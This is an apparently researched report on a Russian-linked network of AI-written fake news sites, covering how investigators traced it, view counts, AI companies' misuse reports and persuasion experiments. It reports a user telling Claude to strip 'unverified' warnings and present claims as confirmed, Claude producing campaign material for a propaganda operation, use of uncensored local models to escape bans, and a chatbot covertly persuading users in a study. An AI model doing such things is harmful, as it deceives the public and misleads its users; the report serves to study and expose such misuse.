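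Once Dougan had his own computers, running a small model on them would cost even less per article, so it is natural to read the $23,000 as a one-time purchase of equipment. Insikt Group cites the Washington Post and the US Treasury for the claim that the GRU paid for his AI servers. If the GRU did pay, Dougan's lack of personal savings would not be a reason to doubt the expense.

A monthly bill of $23,000 is much harder to reconcile with the messages about money. It is nearly eight times the budget of about $3,000 a month that Dougan complained about in 2025. The receipts that Hock reports for the fake websites date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't show whether his funding later increased. But an eightfold increase seems unlikely, because by 2026, according to Lyndell, he was broke and the security officials to whom he kept offering his work had lost patience with him.

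Dougan tried to sell his services, so the $23,000 may instead have been the price he hoped to charge for 43,000 articles. Searching his messages to Russian officials for both numbers could test this. If they appear there as an offer, they would be poor evidence of what he had published or spent.

Dougan's shortage of money is a good reason to doubt that he spent $23,000 a month, but he could still have afforded the 43,000 articles. By the estimate above, even his $3,000 budget would have covered that many from a commercial model. Price alone therefore can't explain why he would choose Llama over Claude, but Anthropic's power to close his account could.

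## What outside investigators found on the websites

Researchers had tied dozens of fake news sites to Dougan before anyone hacked his computers. They mostly used public records, such as those showing who registered a web address and which other sites share its server. Dougan's carelessness also helped, because his sites sometimes published the instructions given to the language model along with the article.

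### Tracing DCWeekly

The best-documented example is DCWeekly, which Linvill and Warren (2023) of Clemson University traced in *Infektion's Evolution*. They started with its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. When the site relaunched in April 2021, it shared an address with Dougan's personal website, his old forum about the Palm Beach sheriff's office, two sites selling his books and the site of a security firm called Falcon Eye Tech.

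The shared address matters here because the unusual sites on it all had links to Dougan. Sharing an address often means little, since a hosting company may put hundreds of unrelated customers on one machine. An early ownership record for DCWeekly also named "Mark Dugan", but that is weaker evidence because whoever registers a site can usually enter any name.

DCWeekly and Falcon Eye Tech also shared an SSL certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity to a browser and encrypt the connection. A certificate works only with a matching secret key, so whoever ran one site almost certainly had access to the other. Both sites had a first author called Devlin, the surname of DCWeekly's invented star reporter.

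Other incidents also linked Dougan to the sites. He told Sadeghi that he suspected a site called ChicagoChron would be "nuked tomorrow", and it went offline the next morning. He also hinted at a false story about Zelensky buying King Charles's Highgrove estate before the London Crier, another of the fake papers, published it. One evening several of the sites named "U.R. McKenzie" as their founder, a joke on Sadeghi's first name, and the name disappeared ten minutes later. Together, these incidents are hard to explain unless Dougan had some control over the sites, though a friend of the operator might have known about one of them in advance.

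According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), Dougan answered a New York Times article in March 2024 by saying that he owned the newly registered news sites it described. He denied only that they belonged to a Russian influence operation.

### Instructions left in the articles

By mid-November 2023, DCWeekly had published more than 40,000 stories, all taken from other outlets. For the first two years the site copied them, mostly from RT and the American right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, and swapped in its own web address. This caused errors whenever a story mentioned its original publisher in another way. Several articles introduced Jim Hoft, who founded The Gateway Pundit, as the founder of DCWeekly.

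On 20 September 2023, the site began posting over a hundred short stories a day whose wording appeared nowhere else. The pictures matched Fox News stories from the same day, so Linvill and Warren suspected that a language model was rewriting the Fox stories. Remarks about the instructions, which the model had left at the end of fewer than 1% of the site's stories, confirmed this. For example, one remark said that the article did not mention Fox News "as per the given instructions". One named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. Models often get their own names wrong, but Recorded Future later found many other signs of OpenAI's models on the sites.

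The notes also showed the intended slant, which favoured Donald Trump and other Republicans and was cynical about Democrats, NATO and American support for Ukraine. At first the software applied this slant to everything, even turning a weather report on Hurricane Lee into an attack on Fox for profiting from fear. Linvill and Warren think such failures may explain why the operator later had the model score each story's importance before rewriting it.

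At least once, the model added a note that it had written a neutral article instead of following the biased preferences in its instructions. DCWeekly published the article with the note attached, so evidently nobody was reading the articles before they went online.

Most of the 40,000 stories were plain copies. At a little over a hundred a day, AI rewriting could have produced about 6,000 of them by mid-November, roughly 15% of the total. AI was useful to DCWeekly mainly for hiding where its stories came from.

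Linvill and Warren found only twelve wholly invented stories that had spread in the same way. In one, a supposed former Cartier intern claimed on video that Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1.1 million on jewellery in New York. The Italian news site Open identified the woman as a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg. African news sites picked up the video first, including Nigeria's The Nation, which listed the story with its sponsored content. DCWeekly published its version a day later, and dozens of Russian outlets followed, citing The Nation.

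One X account's post about the Cartier story got more than a million views, and it also credited The Nation. Dougan's website DCWeekly gave the story an American-looking source, but the story might have spread nearly as far without one. So it would be a mistake to attribute all of a story's views to the site.

### From twelve websites to three hundred

Recorded Future's first study, in May 2024, described twelve sites aimed at the United States, Britain and France. Several shared certificates, and the sites used the same visitor counter, which ran on Falcon Eye Tech's domain. The counter gave each site a number. Researchers sent it requests with different numbers and found that it recognised one to twelve.

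Most of the sites used Cloudflare, a service that relays traffic between a website and its visitors and hides the server's real address. The researchers still found one server, on a Moscow telephone company's network. It displayed the title "The Boston Times" and had earlier used the name of a fake BBC site that attacked a BBC journalist who had reported on Dougan.

The sites had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DCWeekly's, and new ones appeared automatically every hour. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same leftover instruction to take a conservative line against the French government.

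Recorded Future judged it "very likely" that the network operated from Russia, but saw only a "realistic possibility" that the Russian government supported or directed it. In British intelligence reports, "realistic possibility" means somewhat less than an even chance. This caution was sensible, because a server's location is weak evidence of who pays for it.

By September 2025, the company's Insikt Group had found at least 200 new websites, in addition to 94 German ones from an earlier study. At least 141 of the new sites posed as French outlets, and 35 posed as American ones. NewsGuard counted 139 fake French sites, a similar number, but the two groups follow each other's work, so their counts may not be independent. The network had also added a fake fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Other sites imitated the Green Party of Armenia and a separatist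 movement in the Canadian province of Alberta.

Only six of the 35 American sites had carried an invented story or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news, presumably to look established when the operators needed them. Sadeghi's count of 167 domains in May 2024 also included inactive sites. Of those domains, 22 showed only a server's default page, and only 116 were still running. The number of sites therefore reflects how many the operators had prepared and is a poor measure of how many people they reached.

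Insikt Group was much more confident about who was behind the network than Recorded Future had been the year before. It judged that Dougan "very likely" operated the sites with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU. The company uses US intelligence agencies' wording rules, in which "very likely" means a chance of 80% to 95%. But its case for the GRU link relied on the Washington Post and the US Treasury, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of what they reported.

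### How good is the evidence for Llama 3?

Insikt Group had good evidence that Dougan was running language models on his own machines. Besides his public remarks and the script he showed on French television, the researchers found that a domain tied to him hosted a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with such models.

The evidence for Llama 3 specifically is weaker. Dougan had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model at the Moscow round table. An article from February 2025 also contained a stray message from the model with a stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, of January 2023. The small Llama model that Insikt Group suspected has a cutoff of March 2023. Models often misstate their cutoffs slightly, so the two-month gap isn't a serious objection, but for the same reason the date can't rule out many other models. The researchers then picked the two most popular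 uncensored versions as the likely candidates. An operator might well choose a popular version, but popularity doesn't show which one he installed.

Other leftover messages fit the general explanation, including one in which the model asked for more context instead of returning the article in the format the software needed. Insikt Group notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. If that happened here, Dougan's independence from AI companies left him with a less reliable model, and its mistakes made his sites easier to identify.

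### What the view counts measure

NewsGuard's three main counts cover different periods and targets. The first comes from Sadeghi's profile. The second comes from *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* (Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe), and InCyber, a cybersecurity news site, gives the number of posts for that count. The third comes from *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026).

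| Published | What NewsGuard counted | False stories | Posts and articles | Views | Views per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Dougan's network, September 2023 to May 2024 | 19 | 122,785 | 37.7 million | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Storm-1516 on France, December 2024 to March 2025 | 5 | 38,877 | 55.8 million | 11 million |
| February 2026 | Storm-1516 on France and Germany, from January 2025 | 34 | 175,000 | 274 million, on X alone | 8 million |

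The rows can't be added together because the last two overlap in early 2025. They also aren't a clean measure of growth, because the first covers stories from Dougan's network while the others cover the whole Storm-1516 campaign.

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, even if the user scrolls past it. Someone who sees the same post twice can be counted twice, and authors' views of their own posts also count. Automated accounts may add to the total. The 274 million views could therefore come from far fewer people, many of whom never read the claim.

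The totals also leave out almost everything on the websites. NewsGuard counted views of posts and articles that spread particular invented stories. In May 2024 there were 19 of these, while the network had published more than 50,000 articles in less than a year, according to an analysis that Pangram Labs, an AI detection company, made for NewsGuard. That is one counted story for every 2,600 articles. (It also works out at a little over 4,000 articles a month, about a tenth of the 43,000 that Dougan later claimed to Claude.)

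Even among the invented stories, a few get most of the attention. Storm-1516 spread four claims about France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, and together they drew 29 million views. One of them, based on forged e-mails linking Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, drew 20.4 million, or 70%. A few large accounts can matter just as much. A false story that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had injured an airport worker while flying his plane drew 7.8 million views from 1,410 posts. That is about 5,500 views a post, ten times the average for the Epstein story.

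These stories may not have needed Dougan's kind of website, because a site that uses a real newspaper's name has less need for thousands of rewritten articles to look genuine. Huet and colleagues report that since July 2025 the campaign has repeatedly copied the names and logos of real outlets. The Epstein story appeared on a newly registered imitation of the French site FranceSoir. Views of the campaign's stories about France and Germany rose from 97 million in the first half of 2025 to 147 million in the second, so the change did not stop them from spreading.

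Insikt Group measures reach with the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale from the Brookings Institution that rates an operation by how far its stories travel. CopyCop's stories regularly reached steps three and four, meaning they spread across several platforms and sometimes into mainstream media. A few reached step five, where prominent people repeat them. In late 2023, for example, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared DCWeekly's false story about Zelensky buying two yachts, and Senator J.D. Vance alluded to it on a podcast. A politician repeating a claim can matter more than a million views of a post, though the difference is hard to quantify.

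Dougan's visitor counter probably holds the best figures on the websites' readership, but outside researchers could see its login page and not its records. If the hacked archive contains those records, they could show how many people opened the ordinary articles, which no public count has measured.

### Which elections were targets?

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, documented 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March 2025. It thinks they mainly aimed to discredit Ukraine's government, probably in the hope of ending Western aid. It also found attacks on European leaders around elections in France, the United States and Germany.

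The choice of targets seems to depend on how much aid a country gives Ukraine. Huet and colleagues counted 11 false claims about the United States in 2024, when it was Ukraine's largest backer, and only one in 2025, when American aid fell by 99%. Claims about France and Germany rose from 12 to 30. Elections could also explain part of this, since Americans chose a president in 2024 and Germans elected a new parliament in early 2025.

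Smaller countries were also targets. NewsGuard's *Reports* page lists a Storm-1516 campaign that drew 17 million views on X before Moldova's September 2025 election. Moldova has fewer than three million people, so either much of that audience was abroad or the same people saw the posts many times. Clemson's Media Forensics Hub has published a study of Storm-1516's stories about Hungary's 2026 election. The OECD incident entry *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) describes deepfakes of Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely candidate for the French presidency in 2027.

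Bernhard reports that Storm-1516 tried to inflame opinion in Germany before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. American politics also became a target again that year. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes invented claims about Democratic candidates, altered celebrity videos and posts imitating real news outlets. NPR attributes them to Kremlin-backed groups in general. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) names Storm-1516 as the source of false claims against three Senate candidates, but YAC News is a small outlet, so its report deserves less weight.

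These reports are evidence of attempts to influence voters. Estimating how many people the attempts reached would require a count of views like the one for France and Germany, and even that would not be enough to judge their effect. Dougan's role in the 2026 campaigns is also uncertain, since Lyndell describes him as out of favour with the security services by then.

### Comparing the websites with the hacked files

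Dougan's leaked program confirmed two basic findings by outside researchers. Recorded Future had inferred from the hourly uploads that software was publishing the articles, and the leftover notes had revealed political instructions. Insikt Group had also identified Swahili and Ukrainian sites in 2025, and the program served sites in both languages. That combination is unusual enough that a match would be unlikely if the researchers had traced the wrong person.

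They were less successful at identifying his employer. In 2024 much of the suspicion fell on the remnants of the organisations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll factory. Warren, Linvill and colleagues found Storm-1516 tightly connected to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Prigozhin had financed. Sadeghi looked for proof of Russian funding but found none. The payment documents Hock describes point instead to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, as early as 2022. Both findings can be true, because the foundation could have helped spread stories without paying Dougan.

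The evidence about the German sites conflicts. Insikt Group treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for one network, which it says Dougan very likely runs, and it counts the 94 German sites as part of that network. The list of sites in his leaked software has none in German. But Insikt Group also found a site with "germany" in its address on a Russian server that hosted several of Dougan's personal projects. Archived pages could show what language that site published in. If it was German, the leaked list is incomplete; otherwise, there is a stronger case that the 94 sites are someone else's work.

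The files also cast doubt on the claim that Dougan had given up on Western AI companies. Insikt Group's conclusion was about the articles, and it may still be right about those. But Dougan also used Claude, at least to plan and polish text, and there was no sign of this on the websites. Researchers had identified the earlier models because software published the models' notes without removing them. A paragraph that Dougan copied from a chat with Claude would normally contain no such note, so Anthropic was the only outsider that could have noticed his use of Claude.

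## What AI companies detect and disclose

Neither Anthropic nor Alibaba seems to have commented publicly on Dougan's use of its models, and it is unclear whether either company closed any account he had. Their silence is only weak evidence that they did not act, because AI companies rarely discuss individual customers. Anthropic may have banned him long before the leak without announcing it.

The hacked files could show that Anthropic caught Dougan without the hackers' help. Anthropic would probably have e-mailed him when it closed his account, and Bernhard lists e-mails and browser data among the contents of the archive. Any such notice in the archive would have to be older than the leak. A missing notice would prove little, because the data are incomplete.

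### What Anthropic forbids

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which usually means running groups of accounts or websites that hide who controls them. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic defines influence operations much as other researchers do, and Dougan's invented newspapers fit the definition. A pro-Russian essay published under his own name would not fit it, even if it made the same arguments. To enforce the rule, Anthropic therefore has to find out what a customer does with a text, which the text itself often doesn't reveal.

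Dougan probably broke another rule by using Claude from Moscow, since Anthropic's list of supported countries has long left out Russia. Anthropic can enforce this rule without judging anyone's politics, but it has to know where the user really is. Anthropic also blocks access from Iran, yet three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude by disguising their location. The rule also doesn't cover people who work for Russia from other countries. One Russian-speaking operator in the threat report ran a propaganda campaign from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic.

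### Why one request gives little away

One of the accounts Anthropic closed belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet. Much of the editor's work with Claude was turning Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. Someone sharing the news with Russian-speaking relatives could send nearly the same request. An operator in Kenya used one template for both political posts and retail brand advertising, so even that operator's own honest and dishonest requests looked alike.

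Because honest users far outnumber propagandists, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has ten million users and 100 of them run influence operations. A detector that catches 95% of the operators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 95 operators and about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an operator.

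Evidence from outside the chats can greatly reduce the false alarms. If the company checks whether the flagged users' text has appeared on known fake news sites, and an honest user's text matches by chance only once in 10,000 cases, about one false alarm remains. Anthropic had this kind of evidence against LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency's requests to Claude were also unusually uniform. They all specified the same output format and length limits.

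Some users tell the model what they are doing. The Iranian operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles. A user in Bangladesh who had Claude invent news stories wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Dougan's remark about 43,000 articles a month was less revealing, but he may have said more elsewhere in his conversations. If he mentioned the names of his sites, Anthropic could have found him by searching for names that Recorded Future and NewsGuard had already published.

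To detect patterns across many requests, a company also has to keep and analyse honest users' conversations, which reduces their privacy. Looking at each request separately would protect privacy better but would probably miss most operations like Dougan's.

### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It closed the accounts in every case. The last column gives Anthropic's rating of each operation on the Breakout Scale, the six-step measure of spread that Insikt Group also used for CopyCop.

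| Operation | Main use of Claude | How Anthropic found it | Breakout step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Tip from researchers | 4 |
| French agency with about 70 fake news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | Own investigation | 2 |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysian voters | Building a system to run fake accounts | Own detection | 2 |
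| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Translating and writing news | Own detection | Not rated |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Plans, manuals, posts | Own investigation | 3 |
| Fake news for a Bangladeshi party's supporters | Invented stories for videos | Own investigation | 3 |
| Iranian exile opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people | Own investigation | 2 |
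| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, UN testimony, files on critics | Own investigation | 3 |

The Russian state media case involved four accounts. Articles that the former Sputnik Moldova editor produced with Claude appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the website of RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, which made a claim from one source look as if several newsrooms had confirmed it. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American audience. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet prepared captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and some of this material aired.

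In one Russian state media case, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say whether Claude complied. The former Sputnik Moldova editor also helped spread invented accusations against Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers accounts disrupted from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

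Some of the four users' work was thinly disguised propaganda, because viewers of RT know, or can easily find out, that the Russian state owns it. The deceptive part was passing claims through outlets that looked independent. The state media case differs in this way from Dougan's, in which even the newspaper was fake.

The Iranian institutions mostly used Claude for planning. One belonged to the culture ministry, another ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third was a cultural observatory. Claude helped them produce campaign plans, operating manuals, invented personas and lists of people to target, and turned official Iranian intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one operation attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings. Anthropic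 tied the accounts to the institutions through the users' own statements, official footers on their documents and public information about the people involved.

These cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but Anthropic doesn't say which model each influence operation used. It reports no influence operation that used its Fable or Mythos models. This may be because those models have better safeguards or cost more, or because rewriting news doesn't require the strongest model.

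Claude refused some requests, but a refusal can prevent a particularly dangerous text without stopping the campaign around it. For example, Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that the security forces would act against them. It had already produced a great deal of material for the same operation, including contracts that required radio staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia.

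### Does any of the cases match Dougan's?

None of the nine cases appears to be Dougan's. Anthropic's account does not name him, and the Russian cases involve different people and outlets. Anthropic links the Central African campaign to a propaganda unit that came under Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, while the reports about Dougan concern the GRU and the FSB.

The French agency's network is the closest match to Dougan's in method. Both published news rewritten with a political slant, used invented journalists and tried to rank higher in search results. But the agency's network took whichever side its customers seemed to want. It was also much smaller. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in total, about six days' output at the rate Dougan claimed.

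Anthropic says it disrupted the French network early, before the network built a real audience. It may be right about the audience, but the network had published thousands of articles, which is a lot for an operation that was stopped early. The suspicious burst of articles in September 2025 also came more than eleven weeks before the start of the period the report covers.

The French and Bangladeshi cases show that Anthropic can catch people who connect an automated publishing program to Claude. If Dougan had used Claude to write 43,000 articles a month, Anthropic would have had a large, repetitive pattern to detect. Occasional help with French phrasing would have been far harder to notice. His absence from the report is therefore slight evidence that Claude did not write most of his articles, and almost no evidence about whether he used it in other ways.

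This evidence is slight, and it depends on dates and on what Anthropic chose to publish. The report would not cover conversations after August 2026. Anthropic also presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, and Dougan might not have seemed novel because researchers had been describing his methods since 2023.

### OpenAI's ban of Russian accounts

OpenAI closed a group of Russian accounts shortly before Anthropic's report came out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, says the users promoted the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026), the users wrote posts and comments with ChatGPT for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn.

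The posts were a small part of the deception. The institute's website also carried copied academic articles, some under the wrong authors' names, and a "sovereignty index" that scored countries out of 700. Russia came fourth with 601.4, behind the United States, China and Switzerland. Ranking Russia first would probably have made the index look like propaganda.

OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had written the articles on the website. Closing the accounts therefore removed a tool for advertising the institute but left the institute online. The campaign's audience was fairly small, although some of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

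OpenAI regards the campaign as separate from Russian operations that others had already documented, so it does not appear to involve Dougan. But the users wanted English that would not reveal its Russian origin, much as Dougan wanted French that sounded natural. A language model is useful for this even when people write, copy or translate most of the material without one.

A small number of articles can also be valuable if real publications run them. *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes another OpenAI disclosure, about an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT and seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in real online media. That is a tiny fraction of Dougan's claimed output, but the articles gained credibility from the publications that ran them, whereas Dougan had to invent publications and persuade people to trust them.

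### What a ban can't reach

When Anthropic closes an account, it can also examine the earlier conversations, look for related accounts and warn other companies. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that people run themselves. Those copies keep working even if the maker later publishes a safer version. A licence can forbid propaganda, but the maker would rarely learn of violations.

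Dougan had an AI server that the GRU reportedly paid for, and no AI company could have shut it down by closing an account. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, Dougan managed the server and Korovin coordinated the arrangement.

Losing access to hosted models still seems to have hindered Dougan. After his sites began having trouble using Western AI systems in the spring of 2024, he had to maintain his own equipment and use models that left embarrassing notes in his articles. His network nevertheless grew from twelve known sites to hundreds in little more than a year.

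Dougan's later use of Claude suggests that his own models weren't good enough for everything he wanted to do. He may also have found a chat window easier to use than a server he had to maintain. Either way, a ban would have taken away a tool he found useful. He could have turned to Alibaba's Qwen for help with wording, though perhaps with worse results. Anthropic shares information with what it calls industry partners but doesn't list them all, so it is unclear whether a warning about Dougan would have reached Alibaba.

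Closing a user's AI account also doesn't remove what they have already published. A hosting firm can take down a website, and a social network can remove the accounts that promote it. But there are many such firms in many countries, and each one sees only part of the operation.

### How much the companies' reports can establish

Anthropic writes that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse" of its services. It hopes that its disclosures will help other developers recognise similar patterns and help governments and civil society see new threats more clearly. OpenAI presents exposing covert campaigns as part of its mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone. These reasons are plausible, and sharing information worked in the Kenyan case, where Anthropic found the operation after a tip from OpenAI. The reports are also good publicity, because they show a company catching people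 who misuse its product.

Publicity can also discourage disclosure. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such threats and now works at Google. Agranovich warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. He added that companies would stop publishing such findings unless they had an incentive or a duty to continue. He works for a competitor that faces the same problem, so he has an interest in gentler coverage, but his argument is sound because a company that publishes nothing can look safer than one that reports nine operations. Alibaba, for example, does not seem to publish comparable reports about Qwen, but that is no reason to think propagandists use Qwen less than Claude.

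Martin notes in The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future, that Anthropic's report contains no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the report's nine influence operations are most of what Anthropic found or a small sample, or whether misuse is growing. A longer report next year could reflect more propaganda, better detection or a decision to publish more cases.

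Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims because the company published lists of websites and accounts for several operations and matched some of Claude's output to public posts. Martin considers its case descriptions more detailed than OpenAI's. But the conversations remain private, so readers have to trust Anthropic's account of what Claude agreed to do and what it refused.

Even complete figures on bans would leave out the operations that nobody at the company noticed. The Dougan leak is unusual evidence because hackers exposed a Claude user without relying on Anthropic's detection. Researchers could collect such cases and ask how many of the users Anthropic had already banned. If outsiders exposed 20 operators and Anthropic had previously caught 15 of them, its detection rate would be roughly 75%. The true rate would probably be lower, because careless operators are easier for everyone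 to catch. Anthropic could supply the first data point by disclosing whether it had closed Dougan's account before 10 November, though a single case can't provide a rate.

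## Experiments on whether machine-written propaganda persuades readers

The closest test of whether readers believe Dougan's sites uses articles from DCWeekly, the fake Washington paper that ran on his internet address. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it started using AI. The team included Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who had traced the site in 2023.

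### What changed when DCWeekly adopted AI

The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of DCWeekly's articles before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They put the site's switch to AI at 20 September, based on the same change in wording and leftover notes that Linvill and Warren had found.

After the switch to AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months beforehand. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have overstated AI's effect. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have changed at the same time. For instance, Dougan might have decided to expand the site and adopted AI to help do so.

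Although a program can copy an article faster than it can rewrite one, AI increased the site's output, probably by giving it more sources to use. Until September, the site had relied on a few highly partisan outlets whose articles already had the slant it wanted. A language model could add that slant to a mainstream report, or translate a Russian report into English.

The researchers also tried to measure whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how mixed its topics are. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69 if the calculation uses natural logarithms. DCWeekly's average rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

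The average measures how many topics a typical article mixes, so it is weaker evidence of a broader newspaper than the wider list of sources is. A newspaper with one article each on football, taxes and the weather would score 0 if each article stuck to its subject. The researchers also found more coverage of guns, crime and international news in October 2023 than in June, and the increase for guns and crime remained after they accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

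### Did readers believe the AI versions?

Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults to find out whether the extra articles were worse propaganda. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and laid them out as they had appeared on DCWeekly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

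Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants found the website about equally credible in both periods, with ratings differing by 0.012 after rescaling to 0–1.

The older articles were copied from professional partisan news writers, so the AI versions compared well with professional text. However, ten articles from each period is a small sample, and the site changed its sources when it adopted AI. A better-controlled experiment would give some people an original report and others the AI's rewrite of it.

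The survey is still useful for judging Dougan's output, because the researchers drew the articles at random from DCWeekly's ordinary war coverage rather than selecting its invented stories. A reader of one of his slanted rewrites may well move towards its point of view, at least for a few minutes. But the researchers had no figures on the site's readership, so they could not tell whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought it more readers.

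### The earlier experiment with GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested machine-written propaganda in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and published the results in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Russian or Iranian state backing, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. They then surveyed 8,221 American adults.

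Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim. Without those two, agreement among readers of GPT-3's articles rose to 45.6%, and the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

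With some editing by a fluent English speaker, GPT-3's best articles reached 52.7%, more than the originals. This figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best article on each subject, while a propagandist would have to guess.

A rise of 19 percentage points from one short article is very large, and the kind of claim may partly explain it. One article said that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, a claim most participants had probably never considered. People often accept a factual statement when they have no reason to doubt it. In this respect, the articles in the experiment resemble Dougan's invented stories, such as the one about Zelensky's mansion, more than his slanted rewrites of news about a war on which many readers already have a view.

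Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement immediately after people had read the articles. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues estimate that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also conclude that an experiment measuring how the effects of partisan media build up with repeated exposure would need an unrealistic number of participants. Such an experiment would be relevant to Dougan's work because repetition is central to it.

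### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Most experiments on persuasion pay people to look at a message, so they can't measure how often people would come across it in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both paid and ordinary exposure on the same group of people. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

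After the participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them at random. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without this covert persuasion. At the end, 632 of those had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

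The researchers combined three questions about basic income into one score. The covert arguments moved the score by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift on that question could be zero.

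The covert arguments often failed to reach their targets. Although the researchers chose a subject that comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the intended targets had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, but 40% of the targets still never saw a mention.

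Low exposure explains only part of the gap. For people who received the covert arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were passing remarks, a weaker attempt at persuasion than a whole conversation about the issue. Timing probably mattered too, because participants in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while others might have seen their last covert argument weeks earlier.

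The 21-point shift might also have shrunk considerably if the researchers had asked again later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people they could reach again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

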